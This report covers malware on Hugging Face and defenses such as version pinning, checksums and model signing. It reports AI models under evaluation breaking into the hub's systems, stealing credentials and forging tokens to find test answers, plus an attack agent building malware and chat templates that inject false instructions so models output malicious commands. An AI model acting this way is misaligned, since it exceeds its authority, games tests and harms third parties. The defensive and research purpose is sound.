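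Several of the usual precautions would not have helped. The user ran the script directly, so turning off `trust_remote_code` or using safetensors weights would have made no difference. Pinning the version would have kept the script from changing, but not the command, which was on another site where the attacker could change it at any time. The final program also checked for signs of a virtual machine, which made it harder to detect in a test environment.

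HiddenLayer concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated the download and like counts. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns: a first and last name followed by three digits, or an adjective and a noun followed by four digits. Some of these accounts also followed a second account, which had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on 24 April, including one named DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

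Nobody knows how many people ran the script. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeated the warning about inflated figures. But TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* treated the download count as a count of infections, reporting malware on "more than 240,000 computers". Even a genuine download would have infected a computer only if the computer ran Windows and the user started the script.

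### Malware at the end of a model file

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for harmful chat templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts.

One account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected soon, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two held "uncensored" language models. Each file contained a Windows program after the weights that could steal passwords, record keystrokes, switch on the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. Software for running GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header describes, so it did not read the program, and the models worked normally.

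On 26 November the attacker replaced both chat templates. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Users who had checked the template a day earlier would have found nothing wrong with it, but they would not have received the new one if they had pinned that version.

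The other account, timdedid, had uploaded three identical small models aimed at people who work in security. When a message contained "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction that told the model to download and run a script. The attack could harm only people who ran the model as an agent with permission to use PowerShell, but they would not have had to copy anything. The researcher could not recover the script.

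Fogel and colleagues had already shown in the laboratory that a template can contain this kind of backdoor, and Düzgün found attackers using one. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data after the weights, so Mir2k's hiding place would not work in that format. The format does not prevent harmful templates, because safetensors models come with a template in a separate file.

By 27 November the five models had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün calls these victims in the headline but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that led users to start it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five within about a week of their upload, by which time the count had reached 2,807. A copy of one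 model was still available from Ollama, another site for downloading models.

### An attack run by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new account on Hugging Face published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. It appeared to be a modified version of a small Meta model, but it contained no usable model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent designed for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's findings in detail.

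The repository's settings file pointed to harmful Python files, which ran if the user set `trust_remote_code=True`. This code collected passwords and access keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that lets its servers contact Hugging Face might not notice such an upload, so ThreatRoundup recommends allowing those servers to download from the site but not to write to it. The attacker also put the same code in two pickle files and tried to run commands through the chat template. PyTorch blocks the pickle files by default, and the `transformers` library blocks the template attack.

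Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine. It sent the agent's access key for OpenAI's models, its database password and its list of tasks to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. The list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how software loads a tokenizer. Five hours after the first upload, the account changed its name and published `mistral-7b-utterance`, which contained harmful Python code but no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning. A scanner for pickle files had nothing to examine. Siddiq and colleagues had pointed out this gap in scanners that focus on saved model files.

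Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim. This lack of signs is better evidence than in most cases, because the stolen data would have gone to repositories on the hub. It does not cover anyone who had downloaded the files but not yet loaded them.

### Using the hub only for storage

In some attacks that news reports connect with Hugging Face, the victim never downloads a model. The security company Acronis described such attacks in research published in May 2026. On ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons called "skills" for an AI agent, Acronis counted 575 malicious skills from 13 accounts, according to HEAL Security. SecurityWeek reports that some attackers hid instructions in material that agents read, to make the agents download and run malware on their users' machines.

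Acronis also described two campaigns that used Hugging Face. In January, attackers targeted Vietnamese financial organisations with a malicious shortcut file. Opening it displayed a picture of a cat while a chain of downloads fetched malware from a Hugging Face dataset repository. In the other campaign, a script downloaded a second script from a Hugging Face repository and installed a program disguised as Windows Security, according to Cyber Security News.

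Neither campaign, as HEAL Security and Cyber Security News describe them, involved a pickle file or required anyone to load a model. The attackers needed somewhere to host their files, and many companies already allow traffic to Hugging Face. The Next Web (2026) nevertheless explained the May story with the older nullifAI technique.

Other criminals have used the hub in the same way. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator stored malware on Hugging Face and later kept stolen data there in private datasets. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in December attackers posted thousands of pages on the two sites offering fake game cheats that led to password-stealing software. These cases matter to a hub's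 staff and to company network administrators, but they are not evidence that downloading a model has become more dangerous.

### Who reports the attacks, and who suffers from them

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. ReversingLabs, for instance, says its own product flagged both nullifAI models and ends its report by inviting readers to get in touch. The technical details are still fairly reliable, because the companies published digital fingerprints that let others identify the files, and Hugging Face took the repositories down. Hugging Face's change to picklescan also confirms that the flaw was real. Claims about the scale of an attack deserve more doubt, because they are harder to check and larger numbers attract more attention.

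None of the reports on the nullifAI models, the fake Privacy Filter, the GGUF models or the ARTEX agent identifies a person or company that lost anything. This is only weak evidence that nobody did. Someone whose password is stolen usually cannot tell which program took it, and a company that traced a theft to a downloaded model would have little reason to announce it. The reports also cover only attacks that somebody noticed. They show that criminals upload harmful models and sometimes get them past the hub's checks, but they cannot be used to estimate the damage.

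### Old names with new owners

A look-alike name such as Open-OSS, or the misspelt "EleuterAI" in the PoisonGPT experiment, fools only people who don't check it carefully. But even a user who types the correct name can download a stranger's files.

When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, its name becomes available for others to register. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, explain how an attacker could exploit this. Programs that request a model from the deleted account stop working. If nobody fixes them, an attacker can register the name and upload a model under the old title, and the programs will start working again with the attacker's files.

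Programs may keep working without interruption if the model has moved to another account. Suppose a company buys a smaller one, transfers the smaller company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address still work. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a model with the same name, the redirect stops and those programs download the stranger's files.

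Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Palo Alto Networks, tried this attack on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found several models whose owners no longer had accounts. They registered one of the owners' names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained access to the isolated container that held the model. They did much the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found that the code of thousands of open-source projects contained names that anyone could re-register, though they do not say that criminals had taken any of them. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners no longer have accounts and stops customers from deploying them.

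Pinning a revision protects against this. The pinned revision either won't exist in the newcomer's repository, so the download fails, or will be a copy of the original files.

The ARTEX case may be a real attack of this kind. Featherless' *akashdutta1030/mistral-7b-utterance* (2026) lists a language model with 7 billion weights, published on 4 March 2026. In November the attacker published a repository with the same title under the same account name. The original owner had probably deleted or renamed the account by then, and the attacker had taken the abandoned name. If so, any program that still requested the March model could have received the attacker's code. This is an inference from the matching names, and JFrog is not known to have confirmed it. The same person could also have controlled both accounts.

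### A company account that the company does not own

False names can also deceive people who upload models. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an experiment (case AML.CS0027) in which a researcher registered an organisation account on Hugging Face in the name of a real company. Employees found the account, assumed it was official, joined, and then uploaded private models to it.

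As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change everything the employees uploaded. A thief could have taken the models without further effort. The researcher then used a Lambda layer to add remote-control software to one model and uploaded it again. The altered model still did its job, so anyone who loaded it would have had little reason to suspect a problem, and good reason to trust it because it came from colleagues.

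The fake organisation had no verified badge, but the employees could easily have assumed that their company had not applied for one.

A badge ties an account to an organisation's web domain, so it is good evidence against impersonation. It does not show that anyone has examined the files, that the organisation is honest or that its members still control their accounts. Marks on other sites can mean something else. The green check mark on Vertex AI meant Google had verified that the model could run on its service, and Saraf and Balassiano found it beside models whose owners had already left Hugging Face.

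A user who sees no badge can often check the organisation's own website for a link to its Hugging Face account. Anyone who started from OpenAI's site would have reached the real Privacy Filter. Employees can check with whoever manages their company's accounts before uploading anything private.

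## Intrusions into hosting platforms, and what signatures would protect

A user can choose a genuine publisher, type its name correctly and still receive files that the publisher never uploaded. An attacker could cause this in several ways, depending on which part of the hub they control.

| What the attacker controls | What they could change | What the repository's history would show |
|---|---|---|
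| A publisher's access token | Every repository the token can write to | An ordinary change by the publisher |
| A service that edits or converts repositories | Any repository whose owner accepts the service's changes | A change by the service |
| The shared computers on which the hub runs users' models and programs | Other customers' running models and programs, and anything that passwords found there unlock | Possibly nothing |
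| The hub's storage or main servers | Any file | Possibly nothing |

A dishonest employee of the hub might already have the access described in the last row. Outsiders can usually see only the history, so attacks that leave no trace in it are the hardest for them to detect.

### Stolen secrets and flawed services in 2024

On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, the part of the site where users run small applications on the company's servers. The owner of a Space can store secrets with it, such as passwords for other services or access tokens for Hugging Face. The company suspected that an intruder had read some of these secrets. It revoked some tokens, emailed their owners, and advised users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which work only for chosen repositories and actions.

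Anyone who stole a token with write access could have used it to alter a model, and the change would have looked like the owner's work. The disclosure did not report that anyone had done so.

Two other findings from that year came from demonstrations by security companies, not from attacks. In February HiddenLayer examined a Hugging Face service that converts pickle-based weights to safetensors. A user names a model, the service converts it, and a bot account proposes adding the new file to the model's repository. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious pickle file to take over the service when it opened the file, and then steal the bot's access token.

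With that token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any public repository in the bot's name. They could also have altered other people's models while the service converted them, for instance by adding a backdoor. The output would still have been a valid safetensors file. A proposed change took effect only if the repository's owner accepted it, but the bot had already made tens of thousands of proposals, and few owners would have had reason to examine one closely.

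In April the cloud-security company Wiz reported flaws in Hugging Face's shared computing. Hugging Face lets visitors try many models on its own servers, so Wiz's researchers uploaded a pickle model that contained their code and ran it there. They then gained wider privileges on the machines that served other customers, and concluded that an attacker could have reached those customers' private models. In a separate test, they built a Space that could write to the store of packaged programs from which Hugging Face launched other people's Spaces, so an attacker could have replaced those programs. Hugging Face fixed the flaws and worked with Wiz on its security.

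In its tests, Wiz reached running models and applications, not the repositories people download from. However, an intruder on the machines running those models and applications can look for credentials there and use them to reach other systems, as happened in July 2026.

### The intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI models under evaluation carried out this intrusion. OpenAI (2026) called it a "platform-level compromise", as distinct from the misuse of individual accounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The models entered Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible.

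In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that the models ran code on 41 of the hosting company's production machines that process datasets and took full control of at least one. They also gained administrator-level access to one connected group of machines and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system.

They downloaded four private code repositories. In one private repository, they changed source code and opened a draft proposal to adopt the change, but nobody merged or released it.

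According to Hugging Face's account, cited in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's controls blocked 84 attempts to use its stores of credentials and keys, but the models read one entry containing 136 keys and reached one internal database.

Much less customer data was involved. Hugging Face found that the models had read the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test the models were taking. The only customer records they read were technical details of search queries on the dataset server. According to OpenAI, some of the private data also ended up in public datasets, partly in encrypted form.

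According to OpenAI's report, one of the models found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset on 10 July, before the models had entered Hugging Face's systems, and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Users sometimes publish tokens by accident, and anyone else who found these could have replaced files in the owners' repositories without exploiting any flaw in the hub.

Later, the models used signing material taken from Hugging Face to forge a token, and used that token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. OpenAI mentions the forged token only in connection with reading data. If an intruder could also forge tokens with write access, a publisher could lose control of its repository even if it kept its own token secure.

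Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

### What "no evidence of tampering" can establish

Hugging Face reported in its first disclosure that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had verified that its published software was clean. Verifying software requires comparing the published packages with what they should contain. "No evidence" can rest on such a comparison, but it can also mean that investigators read the available logs and saw no sign of a change.

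Logs can be incomplete. If the reconstruction had missed 1% of the models' actions, about 180 would be unaccounted for, and replacing a file might take only one or two. There is no evidence that any missing actions included such a replacement. Dubach makes a similar point about other parts of the investigation, noting that the company found no bulk copying of its databases from the machines it examined, but that this does not show that no data left.

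The finding also concerns only one intrusion, so it cannot show whether somebody else had found the 14 exposed tokens earlier and used one. An upload made with a valid token would look normal in the hub's logs, and only the owner might realise that they had not made it.

Still, Hugging Face is probably right that nobody altered a public model during the intrusion. Its investigators recovered some of the models' own logs from an outside machine that the models had used, so they could compare two sets of records. OpenAI also investigated, and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account of what the models had done. The models were looking for answers to a test, and changing a public model would not have helped them find any. Both companies published many details that reflect badly on them, although they had an interest in a reassuring conclusion.

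Verifying the software matters at least as much as verifying the models. A malicious release of the `transformers` library would run on the machine of everyone who installed it, even if they used only safetensors files and never permitted custom loading code.

Someone who downloaded a model before 9 July can download the same version again and compare the two copies instead of relying on the company's logs. If the copies match, either nobody changed the model or someone changed it before the first download. Pinned versions, checksums and signatures let users make such comparisons without keeping an old copy of every model.

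### Pinned versions

Every revision of a repository on Hugging Face has an identifier of 40 letters and digits. A user can copy it from the repository's history and request that revision by name:

```
pipe = pipeline("text-generation", model="deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1",
                revision="FULL_40_CHARACTER_IDENTIFIER")
```

Hugging Face keeps its revision histories with Git, which most software developers use for the same purpose. Git calculates each revision's identifier from its contents and the previous revision's identifier, so any change to the files produces a new identifier.

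Users have to pin a revision by its full identifier, not by a name the publisher gives it, such as `v1.0`, because anyone with write access can later move that name to different files. They also have to pin any second repository from which the model loads code.

Pinning blocks corrections as well as unwanted changes. If the publisher repairs a faulty chat template, the user has to notice the repair, examine the new revision and change the pin.

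A pin offers little protection against an attacker who controls the hub's servers. The `transformers` library sends the pinned identifier to the hub and accepts the files that come back without recalculating the identifier from them, so a compromised server could send different files.

### Checksums

To detect such a switch, the user can calculate a checksum of each file, usually with SHA-256, a function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called its hash. A tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. The hash of a file that contains only the word "hello" begins `2cf24dba`, while the hash for "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. There is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same hash as an existing one.

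Hugging Face records a SHA-256 hash for each large file and displays it on the file's page. A user can calculate the hash of their own copy and compare the two. At 500 megabytes per second, the calculation takes 30 seconds for a 15-gigabyte model and more than 20 minutes for DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly 700 gigabytes.

Few people will do this by hand, so it matters what download tools check. As of late 2025, Hugging Face's Python library checked by default that a finished download had the expected size, but did not compare its SHA-256 hash with the recorded one. An altered set of weights can easily have the same size as the original. The company had added a separate command, `hf cache verify`, for comparing the hashes of files already downloaded. Some other tools compare hashes automatically, including Ollama and Git LFS, the Git extension for large files.

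All of these tools get the expected hash from the same service that supplies the file. They can detect a damaged download, an altered file in the user's cache or a mirror site that supplies altered files, provided the hash comes from the hub itself.

To detect a hub that changes both the file and its hash, the user needs a hash from somewhere else. The publisher might list it on its own website, or a colleague might have recorded it a year ago. But the user has to get a new hash for each new version, always through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. With digital signatures, the user needs to get only the publisher's public key this way, and only once.

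### Signing a model

Suppose a toy repository contains three files. The settings file contains only the word "hello", the weights file only "abc", and the chat template only "hello world". The publisher first calculates their hashes and puts them in a list, often called a manifest. Here it is with each hash cut to its first eight characters:

```
2cf24dba…  config.json
ba7816bf…  model.safetensors
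b94d27b9…  chat_template.jinja
```

The publisher then signs the list with a secret key. On most computers, two ordinary commands are enough:

```
sha256sum config.json model.safetensors chat_template.jinja > manifest.txt
ssh-keygen -Y sign -f publisher_key -n model manifest.txt
```

The second command produces a small signature file. The publisher uploads it with the list and the model, and puts the matching public key somewhere else, such as its own website. The user saves that key once, in a file of trusted publishers. After each download, the user checks the signature on the list and then checks the files against the list:

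```
ssh-keygen -Y verify -f trusted_publishers -I publisher -n model \
    -s manifest.txt.sig < manifest.txt
sha256sum -c manifest.txt
```

Suppose an attacker controls the hub and changes "hello" to "Hello" in the settings file. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the list, so the last command reports an error. If the attacker also corrects the list, the publisher's signature no longer matches it. The attacker can't forge a new signature without the publisher's secret key. They could sign the list with their own key, but that signature would fail the check against the publisher's public key, which the user has already saved.

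The check would not help if the user took the public key from the hub at the time of download, because whoever changed the other files could have replaced the key too.

A few more precautions are necessary. The commands above would not detect an extra file that isn't on the list, such as a pickle file that the user's software might open. An attacker could also offer an old version of the model with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid because the publisher did sign that version. To prevent this, the list has to include a version number, and the user has to know which version to expect. An attacker can also delete the signature, so a user who accepts unsigned files gets no protection from checking the signatures on others.

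### OpenSSF's signing tool

Publishers can sign their models with an existing tool. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer and released the first stable version in April 2025. The tool makes the list of hashes, signs it, and stores the list and the signature in one file. During verification it compares the whole folder with the list, and by default it rejects a folder containing files that aren't on the list.

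A publisher can use its own keys with the tool, but key management is difficult. Someone has to keep the secret key safe for years, and users have to find the right public key. The tool therefore also supports Sigstore, a free signing service that replaces long-lived keys with accounts people already have. It works as follows:

1. The publisher logs in through a known provider, such as Google or GitHub.
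2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes.
3. The publisher signs the list with the new key and then discards the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which anyone can look, and in which nobody can quietly change old entries.
5. The user's software checks that the signature is valid, that it came from the expected account, and that the publisher made it while the certificate was valid.

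The user now has to know which account signs for the publisher, instead of which key. An account is easier to remember, but anyone who takes it over can sign malicious files. Those signatures will appear in the public log, so the publisher can discover the takeover, but only if someone there checks the log.

Signing protects users most when the signing credentials are kept separate from the upload credentials. If an automated release program holds both the signing key and the Hugging Face token, an intruder who breaks into that program can publish a fake model with a valid signature.

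The next table compares how the checks fare against the attacks from this section and earlier ones. In the table, "signature" means a signature that the user checks with a key or account name obtained outside the hub.

| Attack | Pinned version | Checksum supplied by the hub | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads a new version with a stolen token | Stops it, if the pin is older than the theft | No protection | Stops it, unless the thief can also sign |
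| A hijacked conversion service adds an altered file | Stops it, if the pin is older than the change | No protection | Stops it |
| Someone who controls the hub's storage swaps a file | Usually no protection | Works only if the attacker cannot change the recorded hash | Stops it |
| Someone alters the files on a mirror site or in the user's cache | Usually no protection | Stops it, if the hash comes from the hub itself | Stops it, if the user checks just before loading |
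| An impostor publishes under a similar name | No protection | No protection | Stops it, if the user expects the real publisher's signature |
| The publisher includes a backdoor | No protection | No protection | No protection |

A model's signature covers its exact files, so it won't match a converted or compressed version, even one made honestly. A volunteer who makes a GGUF version can sign the result, but that signature shows only that the file came from the volunteer.

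An attestation, which is a signed statement about how a file was made, could connect the two. It might state that a certain program converted an input with one hash into an output with another. If the input hash matches the original publisher's signed list, the user can trace the compressed file back to it. The user still has to trust whoever made the statement, unless the conversion gives the same result every time and someone repeats it to check. Attestations can also cover training, by recording which code and data produced the weights. Some schemes have the computer's hardware sign the record, so the publisher cannot easily falsify it. Even an accurate record does not show that the training data was free of poisoned examples.

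### How many publishers sign

Signing has been uncommon on Hugging Face. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared the hub with three sites that distribute ordinary software. Maven Central, which serves Java programmers, requires signatures, and nearly all packages there had one. Signing was optional on Hugging Face and the other two sites, and very few publishers there did it.

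That study looked at signed commits, which Hugging Face labels "Verified" on its site. They are less useful than a signed list of files because the download library does not check the commit signatures.

The study also predates OpenSSF's tool. In 2025 Nvidia began signing the models it publishes on its own hub, NGC. But those are a small part of what people download, and a user who refused every unsigned model would have had few to choose from on Hugging Face.

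The difference between Maven Central and the other sites suggests that signing becomes common when a site requires it. Publishers gain little by signing voluntarily if no users check signatures, and users have little reason to check when most models are unsigned. A hub could change this by refusing unsigned uploads, or by having its library warn users when a new version lacks its publisher's usual signature. Warnings would probably be the easier first step, since compulsory signing would burden the many hobbyists who upload models.

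### What a valid signature leaves unknown

A signature ties files to a key or an account but contains no information about what the files do. The ARTEX agent could have signed its malicious repositories under any account it controlled, and a company that unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will still sign it.

Signatures can still help people investigate afterwards. If the signed list includes the model card, the publisher can't later deny having written a false claim in it. A signature might also have settled whether the upload of Reflection 70B went wrong, as its publisher said. If the publisher had signed the weights when it first tested them, outsiders could have checked whether the uploaded files matched them.

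### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Anyone who downloads models from Hugging Face without such checks trusts the company that runs it, which may soon belong to Nvidia. The $12.9 billion purchase had not closed as of 4 December, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

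According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. These questions are about competition, but they affect some of the same assumptions as questions about security. Nvidia publishes its own models, and as the owner it would ultimately control the servers that deliver its competitors' models, the scanners that label them, the search results that rank them and the staff who verify organisations.

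Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. Under the plan, Hugging Face would stay independent and would not favour Nvidia's hardware over other chips. Nvidia has shown no sign of intending to interfere with anyone's files, and it would have much to lose if users caught it doing so. It might also improve security, since it can afford more staff and already signs its own models.

The purchase mostly changes whose promises users depend on. A signature checked with a publisher's own key would work the same under any owner, but users have no comparable way to check a search ranking or a "Safe" label.

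## How researchers and developers behave when they use downloaded models

Pinned versions, safe-loading settings and signatures protect only the people who use them. Researchers have studied how people behave by asking them and by reading their public code and messages.

### How a setting's name affects confidence

Digregorio and colleagues recruited 62 people for a survey through social media and by contacting professionals, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared a model before. They did not tell participants that the survey was about security, to avoid prompting them to think about it. Of the 53, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity.

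The participants looked at four short scripts that each loaded a shared model. They rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort, such as ethical concerns, biased data or security.

| Script | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run any code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras with `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras with `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
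| PyTorch with `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

The participants were right to prefer the safer settings. But few still worried about Keras when `safe_mode` was on, even though researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. Four of the nine security specialists still worried, compared with four of the other 44 participants.

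Both unprotected scripts let a malicious file run any code, but far fewer participants worried about the PyTorch one. The setting names may partly explain this, since `safe_mode=False` sounds like a warning and `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical detail. Some participants may also have known one framework better than the other.

The survey also asked about hubs such as Hugging Face, which scan uploaded models. Of the 53 participants, 39 (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from such a hub. Their answers don't show whether the scanning or the hub's general reputation reassured them.

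Digregorio and colleagues describe their results as indicative because the 53 volunteers were a small, non-random sample. Statistical tests suggest that the differences in comfort were not due to chance, but the results may not apply to everyone who downloads models. Each participant also saw both versions of each script, so the setting may have stood out more than it would in a long program. The survey measured how participants felt about the code rather than whether they would run it.

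### What people check before choosing a model

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users about how they choose models. They had contacted the people with the most models on the site, so the interviewees were experienced users. Each had published between 4 and 2,500 models.

The interviewees described similar processes. They first decided whether an existing model would suit the task, then picked one, tested it on their own problem and put it to use. They often chose models from large companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed those companies cleaned their training data carefully. Several also looked for details of the data, training logs, hardware requirements, working demonstrations or a suitable licence. This information helps predict whether a model will work, but does not show whether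 its files are safe to open or came from the stated publisher.

A newer survey suggests that security is still not most people's main concern. In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues asked 95 developers whose public code used Hugging Face models, and 50 people who published models there, to choose the three risks that concerned them most (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026).

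| Risk | Users | Publishers |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs worse than its publisher claims | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 31.6% | 18.0% |
| Results that others cannot reproduce | 25.3% | 28.0% |
| Breaking a licence | 23.2% | 14.0% |
| Hidden bias in the model's answers | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| Security flaws in the weights or code | 18.9% | 22.0% |

Four in five users did not rank security among their top three priorities, though they may still have considered it. Their ranking may be reasonable, because anyone who tries many models will soon find one that performs badly, whereas Ali and Case found only about one real attack in 82,000 uploads.

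Users also relied mostly on what publishers told them. To verify a base model, 40% looked at the hub's tags and the model card, 35% read academic papers and 24% considered the organisation's reputation. The publisher supplies the information in the tags and model card, and the hub does not verify it. Only 15% of users inspected the weights or carried out some other manual audit. About 31% had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent.

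Publishers know that their documentation has gaps. Only 22% said they fully documented more than four fifths of their models, and 64% said that lack of time often or always prevented complete documentation. Some of the difficulty may come from terminology. Publishers most often said they put test results in the README file, while users most often expected them in the model card, which is the same file on Hugging Face.

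When information was missing, users searched GitHub and discussion forums, ran small tests or switched to another model. One user said they would use a poorly documented model only as an experimental baseline. Small tests can reveal a false performance claim, but they can't prevent an attack through a malicious file, because the tester has to open the file first. Some users ran their tests in a sandbox, which would limit the damage.

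Only 8% of the users Ajibode and colleagues asked considered a model's likes critical to their choice, and 14% said the same of download counts. These answers seem inconsistent with users' behaviour, since 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories receive more than 99% of its downloads. People may follow popularity without meaning to, for instance by copying a tutorial or choosing from the top of a search page, and automated systems may download the same few models repeatedly. The respondents may also be unusual, since about 5% of the invited users took part.

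### What developers write about custom code

Siddiq and colleagues read 612 public posts about `trust_remote_code` and the similar setting on PyTorch Hub. About 85% were problem reports or proposed code changes on GitHub. The rest were discussions on GitHub or Hugging Face, or questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow.

Many of the developers just wanted a model to load. Some had turned the setting on, but a higher-level function did not pass it to the part of the library that needed it. Others were using a cloud service that restricted custom code, or a version of the library that did not match the model. Vague error messages made these problems harder to solve.

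Other developers did not want to run a stranger's code. Some feared malware, and some had to follow an employer's policy or the rules of a public model ranking. Many asked the library's maintainers to add official support for a particular model, so that it would run without the publisher's code.

Developers who could not wait made private copies of repositories, edited the model's files or altered the library to get around the permission check. A private copy can be safer than the original if the developer has read the code, because the publisher can't change it later, but the developer will miss any corrections. Altering the library to skip the check removes a safeguard without making the code any safer.

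Some developers mistakenly thought the setting only let the library read descriptive information about the model, and others confused it with pinning a version. Someone who makes the second mistake might believe they have fixed the model's code to one revision when they have only given permission for whatever code is there.

These posts show which misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are. People seldom write about a setting that works, and a developer who copied `trust_remote_code=True` from a model card without thinking about it would have had no reason to post. Deciding which posts were relevant also took some judgement. The two researchers who did this reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.50, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

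### What public code shows

Nguyen and colleagues found 21,313 references in public GitHub projects to models that Protect AI had flagged. They examined 1,156 Python files from 817 of those projects to see what developers did with the models. They left out files used only for testing software.

In each file, they replaced the flagged model's name with a marker. They converted the program into a graph showing how information moves through it and which conditions control each step. Software then searched the graphs for the patterns that occurred most often around the marker.

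In the simplest pattern, the program passed the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads it. In others, it first stored the name in a variable or passed it through a function the developer had written. Some programs loaded the model only if a condition was met, but the conditions served purposes other than safety, such as choosing between models or checking whether a copy was already on the disk. No pattern included a check of the model's hash or origin.

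This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but some developers may still make them. The software kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, so it could easily have missed a check that appeared in a few projects. A company might also examine models before copying them to its own server, and those checks would not appear in the program that loads them.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced 533 places where a program could open a flagged model through an unsafe format such as pickle. In 272 of them, the developer had used a loading function that the researchers say has no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. Separately, they found 48 places where the developer had set `trust_remote_code=True`.

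Some of these loads are probably safer than they appear in the figures, because some protective settings are on by default. A program that doesn't mention `weights_only`, for example, is still protected if it runs on a recent version of PyTorch. The researchers also counted 16 Keras calls without `safe_mode`, another setting that is on by default.

### One flagged model in 449 projects

A flag may indicate only a suspicion. Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101* explains that one of the company's labels covers suspicious code that it has not conclusively found to be malicious. Protect AI's *facebook / sonata* applies a similar label to a model from Meta's Hugging Face account. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a reference to a model in a program does not prove that anyone loaded it.

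The sentiment model with 655,000 downloads illustrates both difficulties. It has more references than any other flagged model apart from test models. Besides the 449 GitHub projects, 82 Hugging Face Spaces referred to it. Five projects distributed it in container images, which are ready-to-run software packages.

The model card, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* by lxyuan, provides sample code that loads the model with a single function and no pinned version. Anyone who copies the sample will get whatever files are newest. (The page counted 1.9 million downloads in a single month in late 2024. The figure of 655,000 that Nguyen and colleagues give is therefore probably also a monthly count, not a total.)

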